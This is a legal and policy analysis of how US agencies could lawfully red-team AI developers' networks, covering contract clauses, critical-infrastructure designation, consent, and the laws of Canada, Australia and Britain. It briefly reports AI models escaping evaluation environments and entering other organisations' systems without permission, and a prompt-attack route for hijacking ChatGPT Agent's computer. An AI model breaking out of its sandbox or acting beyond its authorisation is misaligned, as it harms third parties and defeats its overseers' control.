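Insurers often exclude liability that a customer takes on by contract, so they might refuse to cover an indemnity the developer gave the agency. They may also object to a hold-harmless clause, because an insurer that pays a claim normally acquires the customer's right to sue whoever caused the loss, and the developer would have signed that right away. The developer should show the insurer the rules of engagement before the test and get written confirmation that the policy will cover losses from it.

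An exclusion for war should not defeat a company's insurance claim, because an invited test is not hostile. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court held that an exclusion for hostile or warlike action did not stop Merck from claiming its NotPetya losses. Insurers have since written broader exclusions for cyber operations by governments. Model wording from the London market refers to operations against computers in another country, so it would not apply to an American team testing an American company, though other policies may use broader wording.

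### Recovering the cost of the 72-hour outage

If NSA operators stay within the agreed scope but carelessly crash the scheduling software and leave the cluster idle for 72 hours, the developer's compensation will depend heavily on what it arranged beforehand.

| Source of payment | Developer recovers | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|
| None, because the developer accepted all risk and has no insurance | Nothing | $7.2 million |
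| A capped indemnity of $1 million | $1 million | $6.2 million |
| Insurance that covers the outage after a 12-hour waiting period, with no other deductible | $6 million | $1.2 million |
| A Military Claims Act claim that the Secretary approves in full | $7.2 million | Nothing |
| A successful Tort Claims Act lawsuit | $7.2 million, less legal fees of up to 25% | Up to $1.8 million |

The last two outcomes are possible but unlikely. Insurance is the most dependable source of compensation, and a leading developer could probably afford it. The developer could also absorb a loss of this size itself, which may be small compared with the cost of having its model weights stolen.

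The data centre's owner may lose nothing, since the developer still has to pay rent for idle processors. But if the operators break the owner's network equipment and the lease entitles the developer to a refund for the lost time, the owner would bear some or all of the $7.2 million, plus repairs. An owner that had not consented to the test could claim against the developer for breaking the lease. It could also sue the government, and would have a stronger case than the developer because it had suffered physical damage and accepted no risk.

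Customers would be harmed only if the same cluster also ran a service for them. A hospital that lost its AI service for three days would first seek compensation under its contract with the developer. Such contracts commonly offer a credit against future bills and cap other damages at about a year's fees. If the hospital pays $500,000 a year and loses $2 million, it could have to bear $1.5 million of the loss itself.

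The hospital could try to recover the rest from the government. The hospital signed nothing, so the developer's hold-harmless clause would not bind it, but the limits on purely financial claims and the exception for policy discretion would still apply. If the outage had injured a patient, the limits on financial claims would not apply, and the patient could sue both the government and the developer.

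## Covering AI developers by contract or by critical-infrastructure designation

A defence contract can let government testers attack a developer's systems, but only the systems connected with the military's work. Treating AI developers as critical infrastructure would not give any agency new power to test them, though it would strengthen the case for CISA to do so. The programmes the government set up with AI developers in 2026 don't provide for such tests, because they concern the models and their capabilities.

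### The June 2026 order and the August framework

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals with AI developers mainly in section 3. The order gave NSA, CISA, the Treasury and other agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and help choose those partners.

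Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quoted Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, on how voluntary the program is: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." But NSA can assess a released model by prompting it, as any customer can, so even the label doesn't require NSA to enter the developer's network.

The White House finished the framework by its August deadline but wouldn't disclose its contents, according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. According to leaks collected in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), the framework covers closed models with the most advanced capabilities. Developers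 reportedly submit these models when they are nearly ready to launch, and during the review the models stay in high-security environments that log all access. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as assessments of the models' offensive abilities.

Section 3 does not mention testing a developer's network. Its closest provision makes the government's access to a model subject to "cybersecurity" and "insider-risk" requirements, which most naturally means protecting the model while the government has it. Nolan noted, however, that the framework would reportedly limit employees' access to the models during the review, so some of the requirements may apply inside the company. Officials might then want to check that the company's protections work, and a network test would be one way to do that. The unpublished framework could provide for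 such a test, but the agencies would still need authority from elsewhere, because the order must operate within existing law and appropriations.

Section 2 of the order also sets up a clearinghouse in which the Treasury, NSA and CISA work with companies to find and fix software vulnerabilities. Researchers can usually study such flaws on their own machines. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse.

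A model can accidentally break into outside systems while it is being evaluated. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from evaluation environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents. If a model did this during an NSA evaluation, the developer's agreement to the evaluation would not authorise the intrusion, because the organisation that was broken into would not have agreed to it.

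The accord, which leaders of six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, doesn't authorise network tests either. It calls for internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no regulatory requirements. A developer could choose to have its external auditor include a red team, but the accord gives NSA no right to be chosen.

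### Agreements with the Commerce Department

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did most government testing of models before 2026, according to CPO Magazine. Its parent agency signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Microsoft, Google and xAI have also submitted models. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* described the May 2026 agreements as a broader and more structured effort, but said officials were not blocking releases.

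CAISI's work has occasionally come closer to a network test. In 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI's testers had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker could have combined the flaws with an attack that tricked the model to take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within a business day. But the testers were attacking a product that OpenAI had given them, and they had no permission to attack the machines that store the model weights. CAISI has no power of its own to test those machines, so it can't pass one on to NSA or the military.

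### What defense contractors already have to allow

Companies that work for the military accept much more government access than other companies do. Most of that access follows a break-in or takes the form of an inspection.

Under 10 U.S.C. 393, a company that the Defense Department has cleared to handle classified information must quickly report a successful intrusion into a network that holds certain department information. The department can then ask for access to the company's equipment to do its own forensic analysis. The company must grant only the access needed to determine whether department information was stolen. Section 391 has similar rules for "operationally critical" contractors, such as the shipping companies and airlines that would move troops in a crisis. Most AI developers would not qualify as operationally critical.

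Neither section lets the department stage an intrusion as a test. They also have little bearing on a commercial training cluster that holds none of the department's information.

The Pentagon's contractor certification programme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, comes closer. It has been entering contracts in stages since November 2025. Companies that handle sensitive unclassified information generally must meet 110 security requirements, and the small group at the highest level must meet 24 more, which government assessors check. One of the 24 is a penetration test at least once a year. The contractor arranges this test itself, and the Pentagon only checks that it was done. The programme exempts contracts that are only for off-the-shelf products, which might include ordinary chatbot subscriptions.

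The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency reviews security at facilities cleared for classified work. Its inspectors usually give notice but can arrive without it, and they may examine any area under the contractor's control. A government lawyer could argue that the right to inspect a classified system includes trying to break into it. That reading seems too broad, because red team operators deceive a company's staff and change its systems, whereas inspectors look at what the company shows them.

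Congress has addressed the problem for cloud companies. Section 1553 of the defence authorisation act for 2023 requires the Secretary of Defense to ensure that future contracts for storing or processing classified data in commercial clouds allow "threat-realistic" assessments. As part of these, Defense Department personnel can try, without notice, to penetrate and take control of the provider's facilities, networks and systems. The testers are meant to imitate advanced state hackers, such as Russia's and China's.

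Section 1553 is the best statutory precedent for a military team attacking a private company's live systems. In it, Congress told the department to obtain the company's consent through the contract, which shows that such tests are a proper use of the department's time and money. The instruction covers only cloud infrastructure that supports the department's missions. Google is both an AI developer and a cloud provider, so part of its network could be covered. If a developer runs its model for the military on another company's cloud, the instruction would apply to the cloud provider rather than the developer.

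### The Pentagon's agreements with AI companies

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, the agreements open the way for the companies' models to run on classified systems, including top secret ones. The agreements are for supplying AI to the military, and public accounts of them mention no network tests.

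Congress had already given the Pentagon a reason to ask for tests. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 requires a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI that the department buys. The framework covers model weights and addresses theft, tampering and disloyal staff. It is meant to be strictest for the most capable systems, which foreign states are most likely to target. The Secretary may write the standards into procurement rules and can build on the existing contractor certification. Section 1512 of the same act requires a policy on securing the AI that the department itself uses.

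Neither provision expressly mentions a government team attacking a developer. But section 1513 ties the security of a developer's model weights to the department's purchases, so a contracting officer could reasonably argue that a network test checks whether the developer meets the standards.

The White House's 5 June 2026 memorandum on AI supports the same argument. It requires testing to assure the confidentiality and integrity of the AI systems that military and intelligence agencies adopt. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expected the memorandum's policies to become contract requirements. The leading developers would have some power to negotiate. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the United States as a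 customer that can't replicate the technology or easily walk away from it.

### What a test clause would need to contain

The contract clause should name the agency and its legal authority, and say whether the agency may use contractors. A promise of only "reasonable cooperation with government security testing" would lead to disputes once testing began. The clause should describe the systems by function as well as by address, because a developer may move its model to new machines several times a year. It will be of little use until the developer gets matching terms from the data centre's owner and from any supplier whose equipment is within scope.

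The clause would also have to specify how much warning the government gives before a test. A test without notice can still have agreed limits, such as a three-month period in which it may start, a ban on disruptive methods during a major training run, and a contact on each side who can stop it. The clause should also cover other people's data, copying of the model weights, and capped payments for damage.

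Another problem is that a red team's report could give the government damaging evidence against a contractor. A contractor that has falsely certified its security can owe triple damages under the False Claims Act. In 2025 the defense contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle such a case. It had reported a security score of 104 out of 110, and later a consultant it hired put the score at minus 142.

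A contracting officer normally can't promise that the Justice Department will ignore fraud. The clause could still require the testers to send their report to the developer first, allow time for repairs, and keep ordinary weaknesses out of the developer's performance rating. Without some such protection, the developer's lawyers would have good reason to limit testing to as few systems as possible.

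### Systems not used for government work

A developer can consent to a test of everything it owns, so the CFAA would not stop a contract clause from covering its whole network. But a contract can't authorize the agency to pursue a purpose that Congress has not funded. Procurement law also generally allows restrictive conditions only where the agency needs them. When the agency buys a commercial service, the law favours customary commercial terms, which don't include allowing Cyber Command to break into the seller's network.

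The Pentagon can avoid many procurement rules by using "other transaction" agreements for research and prototypes. It used one for a $200 million deal with OpenAI in 2025. A clause allowing security tests would be easier to negotiate in such an agreement, although the Pentagon would still have to connect the tests with its own work.

The best argument for including the training cluster is that somebody could tamper with the model there. If a foreign intelligence service hides a flaw in the model during training, the military will receive the flaw along with the model. The Pentagon therefore has a direct interest in the cluster, even if the military never uses it.

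| Developer's system | Connection with the military's work | Whether a test clause could cover it |
|---|---|---|
| An installation on a classified network | It runs the model for the military | Yes |
| Commercial machines that also serve military users | A failure or intrusion could affect those users | Probably, with strict protection for other customers |
| The cluster that trains the model the military uses | Tampering there could affect the military's copy | Arguably, especially under section 1513 |
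| A cluster that trains an unrelated model | None, unless it is connected to one of the other systems | Only as a possible route to those systems |

The eight-week test could therefore include the cluster if the developer were training a model for the Pentagon there, but including it would be much harder if the developer planned to sell the model only to the public.

### Developers without defence contracts

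The contract route doesn't cover developers that the Pentagon won't buy from or that don't want to sell to it. The obvious example is Anthropic, which the Pentagon designated a supply-chain risk after the company refused contract terms allowing "any lawful use" of its models, according to Fudan University. Anthropic wanted to keep its restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

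The courts have since disagreed about the designation. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one version to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

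Anthropic's Mythos is capable enough that NSA was using it, as Breaking Defense reported in June, so foreign intelligence services presumably want it too. Yet the dispute makes it harder to put a test clause to protect model weights in a contract with Anthropic than in one with a less advanced developer that accepts the Pentagon's terms.

The White House memorandum of 5 June tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but lets them grant waivers of up to a year. Permitted reasons include "test and evaluation arrangements" and sharing threat intelligence. An agency could use a waiver to keep a small contract in place and add a test clause to it. But a developer's security needs checking for longer than a year, and some agency heads would probably be reluctant to grant waivers because they have to report each one to the White House in writing.

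A developer with no contract could still join one of the memorandum's voluntary security partnerships, but NSA has much weaker authority to help companies outside the defense industrial base.

### Whether AI developers are critical infrastructure

42 U.S.C. 5195c broadly defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets, physical or virtual, whose "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating impact on security, the economy, or public health or safety. A private system can meet this definition even if its owner never applied and nobody formally listed it.

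The definition of critical infrastructure fits some of a developer's systems better than others. If hospitals, banks and government offices depend on a developer's model every day, the machines that run it may well qualify. A training cluster less clearly qualifies, because its destruction would delay the next model, which would be expensive for the developer but perhaps not debilitating for the country. The theft of model weights, which most worries security officials, would not incapacitate anything, since the developer would still have its own copy.

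Federal policy groups critical infrastructure into 16 sectors: chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, the defense industrial base, emergency services, energy, financial services, food and agriculture, government services and facilities, healthcare, information technology, nuclear facilities, transportation, and water. AI is not a separate sector. National Security Memorandum 22, which President Biden issued in April 2024, kept this list and assigned a lead agency to each sector. President Trump ordered a review of the policy in March 2025, but the memorandum appears to remain in force.

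A leading AI developer probably belongs to the information technology sector already. The sector's planning documents list IT products and services and internet-based information services among its functions, and a chatbot or a model that other companies build on could fall under either. CISA leads the federal government's work with that sector. A developer with military contracts may also belong to the defense industrial base, whose lead agency is the Defense Department.

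The June 2026 order provides some evidence against this view because it lists "the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure" separately as the groups officials should work with to set up the vulnerability clearinghouse. The White House also gave rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of critical infrastructure. But the drafters may have named the AI industry separately to include its thousands of small companies, which would not count as critical.

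A 2013 presidential order is a more definite obstacle to giving developers high priority. President Obama told Homeland Security to list the infrastructure where a cyber attack could be catastrophic, but barred it from listing commercial IT products or consumer IT services. That seems to exclude a chatbot, though perhaps not the data centre that runs it. The 2024 memorandum also requires CISA to identify "systemically important entities", and CISA keeps their names from the public.

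### What designation would bring

The government could remove the doubt by announcing that leading AI developers are critical infrastructure, either within information technology or as a new sector. It did something similar in January 2017, after Russia's interference in the 2016 election, when Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson designated election systems as part of the government facilities sector. Johnson said the designation would give priority to election officials' requests for help and would bring no federal regulation. Many state officials still opposed it because they feared a federal takeover. The department later scanned and tested election systems for states that asked.

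AI developers could expect much the same: higher priority in CISA's queue, threat briefings, possibly some security clearances, and a council for discussing common problems with officials. None of this requires a developer to accept a test, and it involves NSA only if CISA asks NSA for help.

A federal team cannot stage an attack on a dam or hospital merely because it belongs to a critical-infrastructure sector. American nuclear power plants, which are also critical infrastructure, do face mock assaults at least once every three years, but that is because Congress required these exercises in 2005.

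CISA's compulsory powers are narrow. If it finds a vulnerable device on the internet and can't tell who owns it, it can subpoena information to identify and warn the owner. A 2022 law also requires certain critical infrastructure companies to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours, under rules that CISA has been preparing, and lets CISA subpoena a company that fails to report. Congress spelled out these powers in detail, so it seems unlikely that it also gave CISA an unstated power to break into companies' systems.

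CISA may not need a designation to test an AI developer that wants to be tested. Section 659 of Title 6, one of the provisions CISA relies on, lets it give technical assistance on request to "non-Federal entities", which would include an AI developer in any sector. Other provisions refer specifically to critical infrastructure, so designation would still strengthen CISA's legal position. It would do more to help persuade CISA, which is short of testers, to choose an AI developer over a water company.

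### When consent under pressure is still voluntary

Both routes depend on consent, but a developer may feel that it can't safely refuse. Ropes & Gray warned that voluntary frameworks tend to become expected practice, and that companies that stay out may face informal pressure. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration went beyond informal pressure when it required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. The Service says Congress may choose to consider such measures and their effects on industry compliance.

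Courts accept some hard bargains as voluntary. In *Zap v. United States* (1946), a Navy contractor had agreed to let the government inspect his accounts, and officials used what they found to prosecute him for fraud. The Supreme Court held that he had given up his privacy in those records to get the government's business. The Court later set the judgment aside for another reason, but its reasoning suits a contract clause allowing security tests well, because the developer wants a contract, the Pentagon wants assurance about what it is buying, and either can refuse the deal.

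That reasoning is weaker when the condition has little to do with the benefit. In *Lebron v. Secretary* (2014), a federal appeals court struck down Florida's drug tests for welfare applicants. Applicants had to sign a consent form, but the court held that the state couldn't make an unreasonable search reasonable by demanding consent in return for benefits. A rich company can refuse much more easily than a welfare applicant can. Still, a clause that let soldiers search systems unrelated to the contract would be easier to challenge than one limited to the military's model.

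Consent also fails if officials obtain it by claiming a power they don't have. In *Bumper v. North Carolina* (1968), a woman let the police search her house after they said they had a warrant. The Supreme Court ruled that she had submitted to their claim of authority rather than consented. Suppose an official reviewing a developer's unreleased model hints that the release will go more smoothly if NSA can test the network. Section 3 of the June order expressly authorises no licensing requirement, so the official has no approval to give or withhold under it. If the developer signs because it believes it needs that approval, a court might not regard its consent as voluntary.

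A threat is harder to judge when the government does have the power it threatens to use, such as a power to restrict exports of a model. Officials may use that power if the model is dangerous, but using it to punish a developer for refusing an unrelated network test would probably be improper. The developer would have trouble proving that motive, especially if the evidence were classified.

The individual testers would face less legal risk than the agency. A sergeant with an agreement signed by the right company officer has no reason to think the access is unauthorised, and is unlikely to have committed a crime under the CFAA even if a court later finds that the officer signed under duress. The agency could still face a claim that the search violated the Fourth Amendment.

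An agency that wants reliable consent should keep the officials who request network tests separate from those who review models or award contracts. It should also state in writing what will happen if the developer refuses. Refusing a test outside any contract should have no consequences, and the developer should be free to stop such a test at any time. A developer that stops a test required by a contract clause might lose the contract, which is an ordinary commercial consequence if the test concerns the systems the Pentagon is paying for. If the developer would also lose permission to release its models, the test would amount to regulation, and the Posse Comitatus Act could bar soldiers from running it.

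## What a new statute would have to provide

A statute that made government network tests clearly lawful would have to give a named agency the power and money to run them. It would also have to address the systems and data of people who never asked for a test. Canada, Australia and Britain each have laws that settle some of these questions, but none expressly covers a secret attack on a willing company's live network.

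### Canada's law: written requests and independent approval

The Communications Security Establishment (CSE) is Canada's counterpart to NSA. The *Communications Security Establishment Act* (2019) lets it help protect a private organisation's systems once the defence minister has designated them as important to the government.

The owner or operator must first send CSE a written request for help. CSE's chief then applies to the minister, who has to conclude that the proposed work is reasonable and proportionate. The Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, reviews the minister's reasons, and CSE can't start until the Commissioner approves. An authorisation lasts up to a year, and the minister can extend it for up to another year without going back to the Commissioner. In an emergency, the minister can authorise work for up to five days without the Commissioner's approval, but the request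 must still be in writing.

The Canadian authorisation applies "despite any other Act of Parliament". It must list the activities that would otherwise be illegal and the people who may carry them out. The Communications Security Establishment (CSE) may keep or use information about Canadians only if doing so is essential to protect the systems. People who follow the authorisation face no civil or criminal liability for what they reasonably do. The authorisation covers in one document what American law spreads across the CFAA, the wiretap laws and each agency's own powers.

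It is less clear that the law covers a red team test. The Act separately lets CSE test "systems" for vulnerabilities, and exempts that work from the general ban on directing CSE's activities at Canadians. But a deceptive email to a named administrator looks more like an activity directed at a person than a test of a system. The Act also lists installing and modifying software among the things a foreign intelligence authorisation may allow, but its provision on protecting private systems mentions only gaining access and acquiring information. CSE's lawyers could probably defend a test the owner had requested, but they would have to combine provisions written for other work.

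Canada does use the law. The Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *2025 Annual Report of the Intelligence Commissioner* (2026) records 13 approvals for systems outside the federal government from 2021 to 2025, rising from one in the first year to five in the last. The Intelligence Commissioner's *Decision and Reasons in Relation to a Cybersecurity Authorization* describes one of the 2025 cases, in which CSE was monitoring two organisations' systems for intruders and helping to remove them. The public text doesn't mention staged attacks, but the details of the work are in a classified annex.

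The decision also shows what independent approval adds. The Commissioner noticed that one organisation's letter of request was dated after the authorisation that depended on it. He also wanted the minister to be told fully where Canadians' information might go, since CSE can share some of it with foreign partners. CSE was considering whether future applications should explain how the organisations notify people whose data CSE might collect. An AI developer's customers would want someone to check the same things before a test.

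### Australia's law: compulsory assessments and emergency powers

Australia relies more on compulsion. The April 2025 version of its Security of Critical Infrastructure Act lets the head of the Department of Home Affairs order a vulnerability assessment of a "system of national significance", one of the few infrastructure systems that a minister has individually declared to be most important (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025). The department must first consult the company and consider the assessment's cost. Refusing carries a civil penalty of 200 penalty units (A$66,000 at the time), though courts can impose more on companies.

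The company normally does the assessment itself or hires someone to do it. If it can't or won't, the department can send its own officers or staff from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence agency. The company must then give them access to its premises and computers. Whoever does the assessment has 30 days to report to the department. The government can't use a report the company prepared as evidence in most penalty cases under the Act, which makes it safer for the company to be frank.

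The purpose of an assessment is to "test the vulnerability of the system", which could include penetration testing. But the Act doesn't mention deceiving staff, and the company learns in advance that officers are coming, so the procedure suits an open inspection better than it suits the eight-week test.

ASD also has an emergency power to act on a company's systems during a serious cyber incident. It is a last resort for when ordering the company to act would not be enough, and the prime minister and the defence minister must agree to its use. Police may use reasonable force against property to get ASD's staff into a building. ASD's staff are immune from civil and criminal liability when they use this power, and a company that cooperates in good faith can't be sued for doing so. ASD may not intercept communications or open stored messages that telecommunications law protects. ASD can't use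 the power for a planned test, because it requires an incident.

Little public information exists about how often Australia has used these powers. The Department of Home Affairs' *Streamlining and Modernising the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (2026) proposes that existing vulnerability assessment notices stay in force after a reform. This suggests the department may have issued some, but it doesn't show whether government officers have ever carried out an assessment. The paper does describe a related set of powers as unused. These allow the department to make a company send technical data to ASD or install software that sends it. The government proposes to repeal them because they have been hard to operate.

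The proposed reform would keep vulnerability assessments discretionary and extend them to physical security, staff and suppliers. It would also let the government require a company to fix a serious weakness found in an assessment. The Department of Home Affairs' *Independent Review of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* found that the Act may not adequately cover AI infrastructure and services, so these changes might not apply to AI developers even if they become law.

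### Britain's law: advice and assistance

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, has a much simpler legal basis. Section 3 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994 makes it one of GCHQ's functions to give "advice and assistance" on protecting information. The original text limited this help to the government, the armed forces and organisations chosen in a way the prime minister specified. A 2016 amendment let GCHQ help other organisations and the general public wherever it considers this appropriate.

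A British AI developer could therefore ask GCHQ for help without being a military supplier or part of critical infrastructure. "Assistance" is broad enough to include a network test, but the section doesn't mention one. It also contains no procedure for handling customers' data, and GCHQ would still need permission from whoever controls each computer it tested.

GCHQ uses this function every day through its National Cyber Security Centre. For penetration tests, the centre relies mainly on commercial firms, which it approves under its CHECK scheme to test government and other important systems. The Bank of England has a similar arrangement for large financial firms. Since 2014, approved commercial testers in its CBEST programme have attacked these firms' live systems, using intelligence about the hackers most likely to target them. Neither scheme is evidence that GCHQ's own operators break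 into private companies' networks on request.

### American proposals

The most detailed American plan for compulsory tests is the strictest of the four approaches in the RAND study by Mitch and colleagues. Under this plan, Congress would turn the Commerce Department's AI centre, CAISI, into a regulator. A five-member board, appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee its main decisions.

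The regulator would sort developers by how much computation they use to train a model. In the study's example, the top tier starts at 10^26 operations. Developers in that tier would have to protect their model weights against foreign states, and NSA or CISA teams could periodically attack their systems to test those protections. The teams would report to the regulator, which would use the results to recommend improvements.

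A developer that failed would first get a plan and a deadline, perhaps 30 days to fix a critical weakness. If it ignored the plan, the regulator could fine it or halt its training runs. For the worst violations, the study suggests a penalty of $10 million plus, for instance, $5 million a day, with total fines capped at perhaps 2% of annual revenue. A developer with $10 billion in revenue would reach that cap after 38 days.

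Mitch and colleagues rate this plan the best of the four for security and the worst for the burden on industry. The plan would solve the problem of developers declining to take part. But their outline concerns the regulator's powers and leaves out much of what the testers would need. It doesn't explain how NSA would get permission to enter a data centre that the developer rents, what NSA's operators could do with customers' messages, or who would pay for an outage.

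Bills in Congress have mostly concerned guidance or model evaluations. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act would have required the NSA to write a security playbook, and Congress enacted a similar duty in the annual defence authorisation act in December 2025. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced models to join a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them, and to hand over code or model weights on request, but the programme would examine the models and not the networks that store them.

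The most likely route for a narrower provision is the yearly intelligence authorisation bill. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) recommended the bill in July 2025, and Congress passed an intelligence authorisation that December as part of the defence act. The committee's bill for fiscal year 2027, which has a section on the functions of NSA's AI Security Center, could pass the same way.

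The current Congress has little time to pass such a statute, because it ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill not enacted by then lapses, even if a committee has approved it, and a sponsor must reintroduce it in the new Congress. A December 2024 Senate bill on reviewing frontier AI models lapsed this way within weeks. The deadline does not affect provisions already enacted, including the 2025 duty to write guidance.

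### A statute clause by clause

A workable American statute could borrow Canada's requirements for a written request and independent approval, and some of Australia's legal protections. It would need about ten clauses, each filling a gap in current law.

| Clause | Gap in present law |
|---|---|
| Covered developers | An agency must link each developer to the military, critical infrastructure or a guidance project |
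| Lead agency | NSA, Cyber Command and the armed services have no clear power to test companies without military ties |
| Request and approval | The CFAA doesn't specify who can consent for a company, and nobody independent checks the plan |
| Other owners' systems | A developer can't consent for its data centre's owner or its suppliers |
| Data limits | Employees can agree through a login notice, but the position of customers is unsettled |
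| Hacking-law exception | The CFAA's exception doesn't mention the armed forces, and states have their own laws |
| Damage | Agencies can't make open-ended promises to pay, and claims after an accident may fail |
| Funding | Money for one purpose can't pay for another |
| Reports | Different committees oversee intelligence and military work, and NSA may keep a software flaw secret |
| Expiry | A presidential directive can stay in force for decades without a vote in Congress |

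**Covered developers.** A threshold based on training computation is easy to check, but it would miss a smaller model that a foreign state badly wants. If tests are voluntary, the definition can be looser. It could cover any developer incorporated in the United States if the theft of its model weights would seriously harm national security. NSA already decides which models count as "covered" under the June 2026 order, but the Department of Homeland Security or the Commerce Department should decide which developers qualify, because an agency that runs the tests should not choose whom it may test.

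**Lead agency.** Congress could authorize NSA to run the tests itself, which would be simplest. It would be safer for CISA to lead each test with operators borrowed from NSA, Cyber Command and the armed services, much as section 1650 briefly allowed for critical infrastructure. The statute should define a network test to include sending deceptive emails, installing software and changing settings, so that lawyers don't have to infer these powers, as they would have to in Canada.

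The statute should require an officer who can bind the company to sign a request naming the agencies that will take part in the test. It should also prohibit penalising the company for refusing or stopping a test.

A judge should then approve the plan, even though the company has agreed to it, because the company's employees and customers have no say in the negotiations. The judge would check the data rules and the list of systems, much as Canada's Commissioner does. Congress could give this job to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges already review classified procedures.

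**Other owners' systems.** Canada accepts a request from an infrastructure's "owner or operator". That wording would be a problem in the eight-week test, because the developer could make the request for a cluster that it operates but somebody else owns. An American statute should require written consent from each owner whose equipment is tested. To make consent easier to give, it could protect a data centre's owner from lawsuits over good-faith cooperation, as Australia protects a company's contractors during an emergency.

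Testers will still sometimes enter machines that are out of scope. A tester who reasonably believed the machine was in scope should commit no offence, provided the team leaves as soon as it discovers the mistake, tells the machine's owner within a day and deletes what it took.

**Data limits.** Congress would have to amend the Wiretap Act, the Stored Communications Act and FISA to permit whatever an approved plan allows. In return, the statute should require the team to use automated searches and to delete, within 30 days of the test, any customer data it copied.

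That deadline is tighter than Canada's. In the 2025 case, CSE could keep unassessed data for 12 months, and data it judged necessary or essential for as long as it stayed useful. A long record of data helps an agency look for hidden intruders, but a red team has little use for it after the test.

The statute should also forbid using test data for foreign intelligence, except for the tools and internet addresses of a real foreign intruder.

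**Hacking-law exception.** Picard proposed adding the military to the CFAA's existing exception. A narrower amendment would be better for network tests. It would exempt civilians, service members and contractors who carry out an approved test, but only for actions within the approved plan. Congress should also override state hacking and wiretap laws to the same extent. Otherwise, an operator who followed the federal statute could still face charges in Texas.

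Canada and Australia protect their operators from liability for damage but do less for the company whose systems are damaged. Canadian law generally makes the government liable only where its employee would have been, so an employee's immunity can leave the company with no one to sue.

Congress should treat operators' immunity separately from compensation for losses. Operators who follow the plan would be immune, and the United States would pay for direct losses whether or not anyone was careless. The developer's claim would be capped at an agreed amount, because the developer chose to take the risk and can buy insurance. People who never agreed to the test should be able to recover their full direct losses. The money could come from the Judgment Fund, so the agency would not need a special indemnity like those for unusually hazardous defence contracts.

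**Funding.** The main obstacle is legal permission to spend money on the tests, more than the amount needed. The Senate Intelligence Committee puts the request for the main US intelligence budget at $81.9 billion for fiscal year 2026, and a handful of tests would cost very little by comparison. The statute should authorise money for testing covered developers and let CISA pay for the operators it borrows. It could also let the agencies charge leading AI developers a fee and keep it.

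**Reports.** In Canada, CSE must report on the results within 90 days of an authorisation ending, and an American agency could meet the same deadline. The homeland security, intelligence and armed services committees should all receive the report, so that an agency cannot choose its overseer by changing the legal category of a test. The public should get a yearly count of tests and a summary of common weaknesses that names no company.

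The developer should get the findings first, and, as in Australia, regulators should not be able to use them to penalise the company for weak security. The clause should also require testers to report any previously unknown software flaw they find to the software's maker, even if NSA would rather keep it secret.

**Expiry.** A five-year limit would make Congress look at the results before renewing the power. But the power could also lapse because Congress fails to act in time, as happened in July 2023 to Homeland Security's programme for inspecting high-risk chemical plants. The statute should let any test under way finish safely, and the duties to delete data and pay claims should continue after the power expires.

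### Compulsory tests and the Fourth Amendment

If a developer could refuse a test, its consent would normally satisfy the Fourth Amendment for its own systems. A compulsory test would need another justification, and the closest precedents concern government inspections of businesses.

In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of a plumbing and electrical business in Idaho turned away a safety inspector because he had no warrant. The Supreme Court sided with the owner, even though Congress had authorised the inspections. It added that inspectors could get a warrant without suspecting a particular business of anything, if they had chosen it under a general plan based on neutral criteria.

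The Supreme Court has allowed inspections without a warrant in a few "closely regulated" industries. Under *New York v. Burger* (1987), the government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, and warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme. The statute must also limit the time, place and scope of the inspections.

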